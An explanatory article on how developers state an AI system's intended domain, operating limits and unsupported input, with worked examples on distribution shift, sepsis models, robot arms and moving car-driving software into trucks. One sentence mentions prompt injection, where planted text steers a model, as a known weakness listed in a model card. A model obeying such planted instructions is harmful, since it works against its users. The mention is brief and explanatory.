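# Stating what an AI system is and is not built for: intended domains, operating limits and unsupported input

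## What does it mean to state what an AI system is and is not for?

A domain statement is the part of an AI system's documentation where the developer states what the system is for, what it is not for, and which conditions and input it supports. Automotive engineers call this scope an operational design domain, machine-learning researchers refer to intended and out-of-scope uses, and some auditors use the term application domain. In each case, the developer claims that the system works within certain limits, but does not claim that it works outside them.

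The limits need to be written down because users can rarely see them. A spreadsheet program shows an error message when it is given a sound file. But a machine-learning model, whose behaviour comes from example data instead of rules that a programmer wrote, usually answers any input in the right format, and its wrong answers look much like its right ones.

The intended domain is the tasks, conditions and input for which the developer designed the system and claims it works. An unintended domain is a task or set of conditions that the developer names as outside the design, often because it resembles the intended one.

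### Task, conditions and input

Imagine a phone app that names European birds from daytime photographs. That short description already contains three kinds of limit.

The task is to return one species name, from a fixed list of perhaps 500, for one photograph. Counting a flock or judging whether a bird is ill is a different task, even if the photograph is the same. The operating conditions are where and when someone uses the app, in this case outdoors in Europe in daylight. The input is the image file, which might have to be in colour and in focus, with a bird filling a reasonable part of the frame. A user in a Dutch park at noon meets the operating conditions but can still break that last limit by photographing a bird that is only a speck against the sky.

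Conditions and input are different, though they are easy to confuse because darkness outside usually means a dark picture. Suppose someone photographs an American wood duck that has escaped from a collection and is swimming on a London pond. The place and the light are as the developer specified, but the species is missing from the list. If a tourist in Ohio photographs a house sparrow, which people brought to North America from Europe, the place is outside the developer's specification, but the app may well name the bird correctly.

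Keeping the boundaries separate is useful in practice because different parties can check them. A phone can check the hour and the location, and software can check some properties of the image, such as its size and sharpness. But neither the phone nor the image file shows whether the user wants a name for a diary or evidence for a planning dispute, so that limit depends on a person reading it.

An input distribution is how often each kind of input occurs, in training or in use. Suppose the app names garden birds correctly 95% of the time and wading birds 60% of the time. A user whose photographs are 90% garden birds and 10% waders gets the right name 91.5% of the time. A user on an estuary, with the proportions reversed, gets it 63.5% of the time. Both users have the same app and kept to its stated limits, so a single accuracy figure means little unless the developer also states the mix of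 inputs that produced it.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) input is input unlike the model's training data. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025) describe it as input that is missing from the training set or appears there far too rarely. They want a system to warn the user or decline to answer when it receives such input. Unsupported input is input for which the developer does not claim that the output will be correct.

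Input is OOD when it is unlike the training data, and unsupported when the developer does not claim that the system can handle it. Input can therefore be one without being the other. For example, the app might misidentify young gulls even though thousands of its training photographs show them, and the developer might then stop claiming that it can identify them. Photographs of young gulls would then be unsupported but not OOD. If a new phone processes colour in a way that no training image shows, its pictures are OOD, but the developer may still support them after testing the app on them and finding no loss of accuracy.

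### Where the idea came from

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from automated driving. SAE International, an engineering association, first issued its standard J3016 in January 2014. The standard sorts driving automation into levels by how a person and a system divide the work of driving, but a level does not specify where and when the system can do its share. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a later edition of J3016, covers this with the ODD, which it defines as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

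The first version of the standard used the phrase "driving mode" instead. The committee dropped it because it was imprecise and left out many of the conditions that make up an ODD.

SAE International treats the division of work between driver and system as independent of the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. Adaptive cruise control might work only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at all speeds, and the driver's role would be the same each time. An accurate description therefore has to give both the level of automation, which covers the division of work, and the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the conditions. Under the standard, a feature has one ODD made up of many variables, and it will operate as designed only when every variable meets its criterion. For example, a vehicle designed to drive only on a military base, in daylight and at low speed, is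 outside its ODD at 30 miles per hour even if it is on the base in daylight.

An ODD in this sense is effectively a list of permitted conditions, and standards bodies have since written taxonomies of such conditions. *What happens when AI fails to deliver?*, an explanatory article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, presents the ODD as a way to get safe service from an unreliable AI component. Engineers confine the vehicle to conditions that they have tested and validated, then add more as new tests succeed. SAE International's definition in J3016 is less strict, because it requires only that someone designed the system for the conditions, and a system can fail in conditions it was designed for.

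People who use a trained machine-learning model may have had no part in making it and may know little about why it was built. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, called a model card, that includes fields for intended uses and out-of-scope uses. For instance, a developer would state whether a plant-recognition model covers the whole world or only the Pacific Northwest. The out-of-scope field was inspired by warning labels on food and toys and by disclaimers in the datasheets of electronic components.

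Their sample entries for that field are "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one) and a note that a model accepts only black-and-white images. Both are limits on input, although the field's name refers to uses. People mix categories in the same way when they apply the ODD beyond driving. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues apply it to AI systems in general and include the environment, location, data sources, tasks and regulatory compliance. This broader sense works as a checklist for a designer but is less helpful as a vocabulary, because "the system left its ODD" could then mean that someone took it to the wrong place, gave it the wrong file or asked it the wrong question. The narrower automotive sense, which covers only operating conditions, avoids this ambiguity.

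### Supported, failed, untested, forbidden

Documents often group several different situations under one heading, such as "out of scope" or "not intended for". Readers should respond differently to each, but knowing that a use is out of scope doesn't tell them which situation applies.

| Status | Example from the bird app | What it means for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | Adult birds in daylight | The developer claims correct output and should have evidence |
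| Tested and found to fail | Birds under street lamps, where most names came out wrong | This version is the wrong tool |
| Never tested | Photographs taken through a telescope | It may work; anyone who needs it has to test it |
| Forbidden | Finding the nests of protected species for egg collectors | Good accuracy does not make the use acceptable |

A ban is about permission, while the other entries are about evidence and claims, so a forbidden use may still work well. J3016 gives the example of a vehicle that can drive itself on every road in the United States but, for legal or business reasons, is not allowed to cross into Canada or Mexico. SAE International still allows it the highest level of automation, which normally has no ODD limits, because the restriction is not technical. A footnote adds that a manufacturer may also set an ODD for business reasons such as revenue potential or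 risk management. Someone who reads "operates only within this city" therefore cannot conclude that the vehicle would fail in another city.

Real documentation can keep these statuses at least partly separate. Mitchell and colleagues include a sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of faces. Finding smiling photographs in a collection is an intended use. A measured weakness is that, in tests by age and gender, the model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Performance by skin type is unknown because the dataset had no labels for it. The card also rules out using the model to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the training photographs recorded how a face looked, not what the person felt. This last use doesn't fit neatly into the table. No failed test is reported, but the labels lack the information needed to detect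 emotion, which is a good reason to expect failure even without a test.

Their other sample card, for a model that scores the toxicity of written comments, is harder to interpret. It describes the model as "not intended for fully automated moderation". The reason could be measured error rates, or a principle that a person should decide what to remove. A forum owner with too few moderators would want to know which reason applies.

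The term "out of scope" adds to the confusion because authors use it differently. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) contains a template with an out-of-scope field for applications "the model is not designed for, including potential misuse cases", which puts untested and forbidden uses in the same list. *Building Trust* (2024) proposes a separate "Scope" field for known problems that the producer cannot or will not fix. Its example is a language model with no protection against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text for the model to follow. Here "out of scope" means a known weakness, listed partly so that people don't report it as a fault.

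If the bird app's documentation doesn't mention photographs taken at dusk, the reader can't tell whether dusk is a known failure, an open question or a prohibited use. The developer may have tested such photographs, got poor results and left those results out. Perhaps nobody thought of dusk. Or the terms of service, which another department wrote, may ban the use.

If the developer doesn't mention dusk photographs, a careless reader may even assume they are supported because dusk is still more or less daytime. A default rule that anything not listed as supported is unsupported would prevent that error. The rule would clarify what the developer claims, but it wouldn't help an ornithologist who needs dusk photographs decide whether a week of testing is worthwhile, since that depends on whether the developer has already tried such tests and failed.

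The reader can infer only so much from the developer's incentives. A company whose app did well at dusk would probably advertise it, so silence is some evidence against good performance. Silence is much weaker evidence about whether a bad result exists, because a company that hid one and a company that never tested at dusk would publish the same page. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on the integrity of whoever writes it.

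### Why similar domains need naming

No developer can list everything that a system is not for, so developers have to choose which exclusions to state. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is an assessment catalog for developers and auditors from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute, which first published it in German in 2021. It has a specific requirement for exclusions, based on the system's input. It defines the application domain as the input that the developer expects during operation and wants the system to process correctly. That includes somewhat corrupted input, such as images with sensor noise. The system should intercept input well outside the domain.

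The catalog requires a detailed description of this domain. If possible, the domain should be clearly separated from related or supposedly similar domains for which the application was not developed, and where the assessment therefore does not cover its reliability. An opening questionnaire also asks in which other contexts the application could conceivably be used and in which it should not be. Mitchell and colleagues similarly advise using the out-of-scope field to point out technology that people might confuse with the model and related contexts in which they might try to use it.

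Neighbouring uses get this emphasis because the risk from an omitted exclusion depends on how likely someone is to try the use and how likely they are to notice that it went wrong. People are unlikely to use a bird app to read X-rays, and anyone who did would see that "great tit" was the wrong answer. But people will try an app that covers only European species on American birds. Given a photo of an American robin, which has a reddish breast like the European robin's, the app has to pick a European species. Its answer is likely to be a plausible bird with a plausible picture beside it, so a visitor who doesn't know the local birds has no reason to doubt it.

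A developer can find most of these neighbouring uses by asking what a sensible stranger would try after hearing the app's name. American birds would come up first, then probably birds at night, feathers and museum specimens. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the developer also recommend a better-suited model where one exists. This seems wise, since a user who knows of an app for American birds has little reason to misuse the European one.

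The catalog's requirement rightly includes the words "if possible", because similar domains often overlap. Mallards and house sparrows live on both continents, so "European birds" and "American birds" share members. The developer could define the domain by species instead of by continent, which would include a mallard in Ohio and exclude the American robin. That limit is more exact, but users cannot apply it, because they need the app to identify the species. The cruder limit, "use only in Europe", is better for them, even though it excludes some birds that the app would have named correctly.

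## Why can a system fail on a task that looks almost the same?

The bird app gets an American robin wrong because the species is missing from its list. Many transfer failures, in which a system built for one task performs worse on a related one, are harder to predict. Accuracy can drop sharply even when the right species is on the list and the photographs look ordinary. We can see how by writing the error rate that the developer measures and the error rate that the user gets as two separate sums.

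### Two error rates

Call an input x and its right answer y. A model h gives the answer h(x), and the loss L(h(x), y) is 1 when that answer is wrong and 0 when it is right. The expected error is the average loss, with each pair of input and answer counted as often as it occurs:

error in training = Σ p_train(x, y) × L(h(x), y)

error in deployment = Σ p_deploy(x, y) × L(h(x), y)

Training reduces the first sum, but it reduces the second only as far as p_deploy resembles p_train. A test set from the same collection of photographs as the training set measures only the first sum. Any difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. The frequency of a pair (x, y) is the frequency of the input, p(x), times the frequency with which y is the right answer to that input, p(y|x), and either factor can change.

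Covariate shift is a change in how often different inputs appear, p(x), while the relationship between inputs and correct answers, p(y|x), stays the same. The birdwatcher on the estuary is an example, because the mix of birds has changed but the correct name for each bird would be the same in a garden.

The developer could have predicted the lower accuracy at the estuary without going there, by multiplying the loss on each test photograph by p_deploy(x)/p_train(x) and averaging the results. Garden birds drop from 90% of the photographs to 10%, so they get a weight of 10/90, or about 0.11. Waders rise from 10% to 90%, so they get a weight of 9. With error rates of 5% on garden birds and 40% on waders, the weighted error is 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 9 × 0.40, which is about 0.365, or 63.5% accuracy. The developer can also use these weights in training, so that mistakes on waders count more.

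This method fails where p_train is zero. Suppose the developer has no photographs of seabirds, but seabirds make up 30% of the pictures a user takes at a cliff. The ratio for seabirds would require dividing by zero, and the developer has no seabird photographs to weight. The weighted sum leaves seabirds out, so the true error could be up to 30 percentage points higher than the estimate.

The estimate becomes unreliable well before p_train reaches zero. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a seabird, each seabird photograph gets a weight of 3,000. A test set of 20,000 photographs would contain about two of them, so the estimate would depend mostly on whether the app named those two correctly.

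### When the right answers change

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), which means the same input now has a different right answer. Suppose the bird app also labels each species as native or introduced. A house sparrow is native in London and introduced in Ohio, and the photographs could be identical. More pictures from London wouldn't help, and no check of the image would find anything unusual.

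Label shift is a change in how common each answer is, while the inputs that belong to each answer look the same as before. It matters a lot in medicine. For example, an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might catch 60% of cases and also go off for 10% of patients without sepsis. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, about 31% of alarms would be real, but in one where 2% do, only about 11% would be. A nurse at the second hospital has good reason to trust the alarm less, even though its detection and false alarm rates are the same. Label shift is one of the easier kinds of shift to correct, because a hospital that knows its own sepsis rate can adjust how it reads the scores.

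### A limit on the error in a new domain

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) worked out how badly a yes-or-no classifier can do when it moves from a source domain, where it was trained, to a target domain. They define a domain as a pair, a distribution of inputs and a rule that gives the right answers. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the developer collects more input, their bound is:

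target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The source error is the model's error rate in the domain where it was trained. The divergence measures how much source and target inputs differ in the respects that matter to the kind of model in use. Two models of that kind may disagree at different rates on source inputs and on target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data, roughly by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If a good classifier does no better than guessing, the divergence is small.

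The last term, λ, is the error of the best joint model, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of that kind can reach. If λ is large, no such model does well in both domains, so training on the source alone is unlikely to produce a good model for the target.

A developer with unlabelled photographs from Ohio can estimate the divergence but not λ, because λ depends on the correct labels for those photographs. Ben-David and colleagues expect the right answers to differ little between domains in practice. This seems fair for one of their examples, a spam filter moved from one user to another, since people mostly agree about what spam is. But it is an assumption about the users, and a developer cannot confirm it from the emails alone.

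In the extreme case, two domains have identical inputs but opposite right answers. A model with a source error of 0 is then wrong every time in the target, even though the divergence is also 0. Any model's two error rates add up to 1 here, so λ is 1 and the bound allows a target error of up to 100%. Similar-looking inputs therefore don't guarantee a low target error when the right answers differ. The native-or-introduced label would come close to this extreme case in a town where most of the photographs show house sparrows.

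The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large divergence may cause no loss. It is a poor guide to which direction of transfer will work better, because swapping source and target leaves the divergence and λ unchanged. In practice, transfer can work better in one direction than the other. In *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, researchers trained a model at each of two Boston hospitals and tested it at the other. The model from Beth Israel Deaconess did significantly better at Massachusetts General than the Massachusetts General model did at Beth Israel Deaconess.

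### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A shortcut feature is something in the input that goes along with the right answer during training but has no necessary connection with it. A model that relies on one scores well until it gets inputs where the feature and the right answer no longer occur together.

In the video game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes agents (programs that learn a game by trial and error) that use the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball is. If the opponent stands still while the ball approaches, the agent plays worse, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Changing the game in this way reveals the problem, but maps of which parts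 of the screen influence the agent don't, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope.

Blüml and colleagues built more than 200 altered versions of Atari games by overwriting values in the games' memory. For example, in a game where a chicken has to cross a road, they made the cars stand still. Most of the changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Added difficulty can't explain an agent's failure on an easier version, so such a failure suggests that the agent never learned what the developer wanted it to learn.

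The researchers took most of their agents ready-trained from public repositories and trained the rest. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game, and they tested it on the altered games without further training. For comparison, they recruited people online (the paper gives both 128 and 134 as the number), who practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it and one altered version for 15 minutes each. Over 15 games, the human players improved on 13, did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The most robust standard agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw pixels coped with new colours but still lost performance on most changes to the gameplay.

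Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 versions because most agents did worse on them and they expected that people would not. The result therefore shows that such failures exist and are easy to find, but not how often they occur in altered games in general. The comparison is also a little unfair to the agents, which had been trained on only one game each, while the people had seen roads and balls before.

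### Assumptions in the sensors and the design

Some limits come from decisions engineers make before training, such as where to place a camera. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) reports on object detectors trained on simulated views from vehicles and tested on views from fixed roadside units. On a scale from 0 to 1, the camera detector scored 0.51 for cars seen from a vehicle and 0.00 for cars seen from the roadside. A detector using LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, did not get worse, since a cloud of measured points keeps more of its shape when the sensor moves. The paper describes the numbers as illustrative, and the many scores of exactly 0 or 1 are a reason not to read much into their size. The mechanism is still plausible, and it also applies when a system built for a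 car is installed in the cab of a truck.

Tests of robot arms show the same problem with far more data. Many recent arms run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tasks for these models, such as putting a bowl on a plate. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models, changing one thing at a time: the camera, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, image noise or the layout of the objects.

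Several models that succeeded more than 94% of the time on the original tasks did badly when the camera or the arm started in a different position. The changes ranged from turning the camera by as little as 2 degrees to doubling its distance from the scene, so Fei and colleagues' description of them as modest is only partly true. Design explains part of the difference between models. When the outside camera was moved, a version of one model with an extra camera on the arm's wrist succeeded in 56.4% of trials, compared with 10.4% for a version without one. The way a model encodes movement may matter too. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) argues that movements written in fixed room coordinates are especially fragile, because the same intention, such as reaching for a cup, produces quite different numbers when the viewpoint or starting pose changes.

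The models seemed to cope well with reworded instructions because they had learned a shortcut. In training, the scene had been enough to predict the task, so training did little to make them use the words. When Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction, the success rate of a leading model, OpenVLA-OFT, barely changed on one group of tasks. They then asked it to pick up the tomato sauce in a scene where the training task had been to pick up the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry on with the original task. The tomato sauce test is also a concept shift with respect to the camera image, because the image stays the same while the correct movement changes.

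Later models do better on the same 10,030 altered tasks, though unevenly. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for the model ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces another model that currently has one of the highest published totals.

| Model | Camera moved | New starting position | New lighting | All seven changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (Fei and colleagues) | 13.8% | 6.0% | 85.0% | 53.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all standard tasks together (Fei and colleagues) | 55.6% | 21.7% | 92.7% | 67.9% |
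| The same kind of model after training on varied scenes (Fei and colleagues) | 92.8% | 30.3% | 94.9% | 79.5% |
| ABot-M0 (*RoboSeed*) | 65.7% | 60.8% | 94.9% | 80.0% |
| The *ΔWAM* model | 60.9% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 87.8% |

An overall figure of 87.8% on its own would mislead a factory that plans to move its cameras. Models also have different weak points, so knowing how one fails is little help in predicting how another will.

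### A sepsis model at new hospitals

Several kinds of shift can occur at once, as happened with a sepsis model used in US hospitals. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released the model in 2018 to score each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

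Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and got 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the external tests and found an average of 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72 (*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*).

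Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explained that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. He added that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong. A model can have two valid scores on the same patients if sepsis is defined differently. Shortcuts may also have contributed to the gap, since the model used antibiotic orders as a signal, and a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection.

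Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. The new version was clearly better than the old one at the same sites, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia had to set its at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%.

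Sepsis rates at the four systems ranged from 2.2% to 7.1%, so there was label shift. That alone can't explain the spread in AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common a disease is if the kinds of patients with and without it stay the same. Here, the kinds of patients probably differed between systems. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model detects sepsis better when patients arrive with it than when it develops in hospital, and that the large specialist centres had more complicated cases.

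The model's design also assumes that a blood count is available. Without one, the model gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour. The researchers had to exclude patients who developed sepsis before a reliable score was available, which removed 9.8% of cases at one system and 30.1% at another. The share of sepsis cases the model can't cover at a hospital therefore depends on how quickly staff draw blood.

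Most models lose less performance when moved between hospitals than the first Epic model did. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, a meta-analysis of models for intensive care, found an average AUROC loss of only 0.037 at new hospitals. About half the models lost more than 0.05, the worst lost 0.391, and 5.5% gained more than 0.05. Transfers usually don't fail, but the small average loss doesn't rule out a large loss at a particular hospital.

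### What broad training and fine-tuning can repair

The best argument against worrying about these failures is that developers have become much better at getting models to apply what they learned in one domain to another. One method is pretraining, in which a model learns from a large, varied dataset before it learns a particular task. Another is fine-tuning, which continues training on examples from the new domain.

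The evidence for pretraining is encouraging but mixed. *StarVLA-α* (2026) trained its robot model only on the standard LIBERO tasks, and the model still beat earlier ones on the altered tasks. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists π0.5, the successor to π0, at 84.6% overall. The model introduced in that paper came fourth of fourteen overall but scored 9.8% with the camera moved. Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of π0 and a related model, but π0 succeeded only 6.0% of the time from a new starting position, so variety in general is evidently not enough.

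In *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*, Isele and Cosgun (2017) trained networks to decide when a simulated car should enter five kinds of junction. A network trained on one kind and used unchanged on another never outperformed a network trained on that other kind. A network fine-tuned on the new junction nearly always learned faster than one trained from scratch, and sometimes ended up better, but it then did worse on its original junction. After fine-tuning a model, the developer therefore has to retest earlier claims about its performance before repeating them.

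Both methods mainly help with covariate shift, by adding training examples where there were few or none. They help only in conditions the new examples cover, and sometimes not in all of those. After Fei and colleagues trained on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, the success rate with a moved camera rose by 37.2 percentage points, while the success rate from a new starting position rose by only 8.6 points and stayed below a third.

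Correcting for concept shift requires correct answers from the new domain. Fine-tuning can supply them if someone has labelled the examples. If one model is to serve both domains, it also needs an input that tells them apart. For example, a bird app pretrained on every sparrow photograph still couldn't tell from a picture alone whether the bird was native, but it could if it also had the phone's location.

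A developer who relies on fine-tuning also has to say which version a claim is about. All four health systems tuned the second sepsis model before using it, so Wong and colleagues could not say how well it works without tuning. A hospital that uses the model untuned cannot assume it will achieve an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92.

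## What goes wrong when a system built for cars drives a truck?

Suppose a company's software drives cars well on motorways, and a haulage firm wants to put it in a truck. The roads, signs and other traffic stay the same, so much of what the software learned should still apply, but the vehicle is very different. A tractor-trailer has a tractor at the front, with the engine and cab, and a trailer that pivots on a hitch behind it. *TruckV2X* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) models one in a driving simulator, based on the specifications of real trucks. The simulated tractor weighs 8.8 tonnes. The trailer weighs 20 tonnes and is 14.25 metres long and 4.4 metres high.

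### Braking

A vehicle that slows at a steady rate a from a speed v travels v²/(2a) before it stops. A car braking hard on a dry road might slow at 8 m/s², and a loaded truck at 4 m/s². From 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), the car needs about 48 metres to stop and the truck about 96.

If the software's rule is to brake fully when a stationary obstacle is 60 metres ahead, the car stops with 12 metres to spare. After 60 metres of braking, the truck's speed is still √(27.8² − 2 × 4 × 60), or about 17 m/s, so it hits the obstacle at about 61 km/h.

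When the obstacle is 80 metres away, the car can safely wait to brake, but the truck should have started braking 16 metres earlier. The right command differs for the same picture, which makes this concept shift. No model whose only input is the picture can be right for both vehicles (λ is large in Ben-David and colleagues' bound). More recordings of cars wouldn't help, because 60 metres is enough to stop in all of them.

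Few real systems contain such a simple rule. A network that learned to brake by imitating car drivers also learned their braking distances, and it has no line of code where an engineer could change 60 to 110.

The two braking rates are assumptions, so they need checking against the legal standards. The light-vehicle standard in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires a car to stop within 70 metres from 100 km/h, an average deceleration of 5.5 m/s². The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, tightened the limit for heavy trucks in 2009 in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Air Brake Systems*. Nearly all new tractors must now stop within 250 feet (76 metres) from 60 mph when fully loaded, or about 4.7 m/s². NHTSA gives the previous limit as 355 feet, or about 3.3 m/s².

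| Vehicle | Braking rate | Distance to stop from 100 km/h | Result of braking at 60 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the example | 8.0 m/s² | 48 m | Stops in time |
| Car that just meets the US standard | 5.5 m/s² | 70 m | Hits at 38 km/h |
| Loaded tractor that just meets the current limit | 4.7 m/s² | 82 m | Hits at 52 km/h |
| Loaded truck in the example | 4.0 m/s² | 96 m | Hits at 61 km/h |
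| Loaded tractor that just met the earlier limit | 3.3 m/s² | 116 m | Hits at 69 km/h |

A car needs good brakes, well above the legal minimum, to decelerate at 8 m/s². The truck's 4 m/s² is slightly below what a new tractor has to achieve and above what an old one had to. A car that barely meets the standard would also hit the obstacle, so the 60-metre rule was safe only for cars with good brakes on a dry road. A domain statement would have to include that condition.

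Stopping distances in ordinary driving are longer than these figures suggest. The light-vehicle test takes place on a high-grip surface, and a car passes if one of its six stops is short enough. The formula also leaves out any delay before the brakes take hold, and a half-second delay at 100 km/h adds 14 metres. *TruckDrive* (Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fully loaded truck needs more than 150 to 200 metres to stop from 120 km/h, which implies a braking rate of at most 3.7 m/s².

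American brake rules separate cars from heavy trucks by weight. According to *Light Vehicle Brake Systems*, a guide from the work-truck trade association NTEA, the light-vehicle standard applies up to a maximum loaded weight of 3,500 kg. Heavy trucks with air brakes have their own standard. A developer could use the same 3,500 kg limit in a domain statement, since anyone can look up a vehicle's rated weight. But neither standard covers the software that decides when to brake, so a truck can comply fully and still hit an obstacle.

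Load also complicates driving, because it changes between trips and a forward-facing camera doesn't show it. A car with four passengers is perhaps a fifth heavier than an empty one. The truck that Xie and colleagues modelled loses more than two thirds of its weight when its trailer is detached. The same engine or brake command then has a very different effect, and software trained on cars had little need to account for weight.

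A high load also limits swerving. As a rough guide, a rigid vehicle tips over when its sideways acceleration exceeds g × (half the distance between its left and right wheels) ÷ (the height of its centre of gravity). Xie and colleagues put their trailer's centre of gravity at 2.06 metres. If its wheels are 2 metres apart, it tips at about 4.8 m/s², and a real trailer would tip sooner because its tyres and suspension flex. A car's tyres normally slide before it tips because its centre of gravity is so low. An emergency swerve at 6 m/s² that might save a car could therefore overturn a trailer.

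### Seeing far enough

A truck needs more room to stop than a car, so it has to detect obstacles from farther away. Most public driving datasets come from cars in cities, and Ghilotti and colleagues point out that the labels in these datasets typically end 70 to 100 metres from the vehicle. That is plenty at city speeds, but at 120 km/h a truck covers 100 metres in 3 seconds and needs at least 150 metres to stop.

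The truck automation company Torc Robotics and Princeton University built their own dataset, with labels up to 400 metres away in three dimensions and up to 1,000 metres away in camera images. It contains 3,828 short sequences from eight US states, mostly on highways in daylight. The truck that recorded them carried ten LiDARs, ten radars and 11 to 15 cameras.

*TruckDrive* reports that leading models lose between 31% and 99% of their performance in 3D perception tasks beyond 150 metres. These models were trained on truck data before being tested, and the percentages compare each model's performance nearby with its performance far away, so they don't measure the effect of moving a car system into a truck.

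The camera-based detector Far3D's mean average precision (a score that rises with objects found and falls with false alarms) dropped from 35.54% within 50 metres to 0.33% at 150 to 250 metres, which is the 99% drop. BEVFusion, which combines cameras with LiDAR, went from 32.32% to 22.69%. Ghilotti and colleagues give this drop as 31%, though their scores work out at about 30%. A LiDAR-only model in the same comparison lost 26%.

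These drops show the limits of car-oriented designs, but they don't measure how a trained car model performs in a truck. Many of the designs divide the ground around the vehicle into a grid of cells seen from above, and doubling the range in every direction quadruples the number of cells. To fit a planning model called UniAD into memory, Ghilotti and colleagues had to cover an area 250 metres on each side with 200 × 200 cells, each 1.25 metres wide, which they considered too coarse for useful driving information. Training on more truck data wouldn't fix this, because memory limits how small the cells can be.

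Some loss of accuracy with distance is also unavoidable, because a distant object fills fewer pixels and returns fewer laser points. The same models would presumably be weak at 200 metres in a car too. But a car at moderate speed can stop well within the distance at which they still work, so the weakness may never cause a crash until someone puts the software in a truck, which needs more distance to stop.

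Ghilotti and colleagues report a direct transfer from car to truck for one model, 4DMOS, which identifies the LiDAR points that belong to moving objects. They tested it first with its public weights, trained on KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, and then again after retraining it on truck data. The overlap score compares the points the model marks as moving with those that really are, and 100 is a perfect match.

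| Distance from the truck | 4DMOS trained on car data | 4DMOS retrained on truck data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 50 m | 18.5 | 32.1 |
| 150 to 250 m | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| All distances | 16.7 | 21.6 |

Retraining helped, so the car weights did not transfer fully. The gap between the two models is 13.6 points within 50 metres, where a car model should do best, so long range can't be the whole explanation. The retrained model did badly at long range as well. The two datasets also differ in their LiDAR sensors, roads and speeds, so the result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the truck.

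### Looking down from the cab

A truck's sensors can sit much higher than a car's. In *Towards Safer Cities*, Kroth, Martinez and Peters (2026) think this may make perception software trained on car data transfer less well, although they didn't test it. In Hallyburton and colleagues' study, the simulated camera detector missed every car from a roadside unit. This gives their view some support, but moving sensors from a car to a roadside unit is a bigger change than moving them to a truck cab. Height can also help. In Xie and colleagues' simulation, the truck could see over much of the traffic, so most of what blocked its view was buildings and other fixed structures.

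A change in camera height can also hide another error. Suppose the car software estimates distance from how far below the horizon an obstacle meets the road, and is set for a camera 1.4 metres up. In the truck, the camera is 2.8 metres up, so obstacles appear about twice as far below the horizon and the software estimates half the true distance. It is set to brake at 60 metres, which is too late for the truck, which needs 96 metres to stop. But because of the height error, it brakes at about 120 metres, and the truck stops in time.

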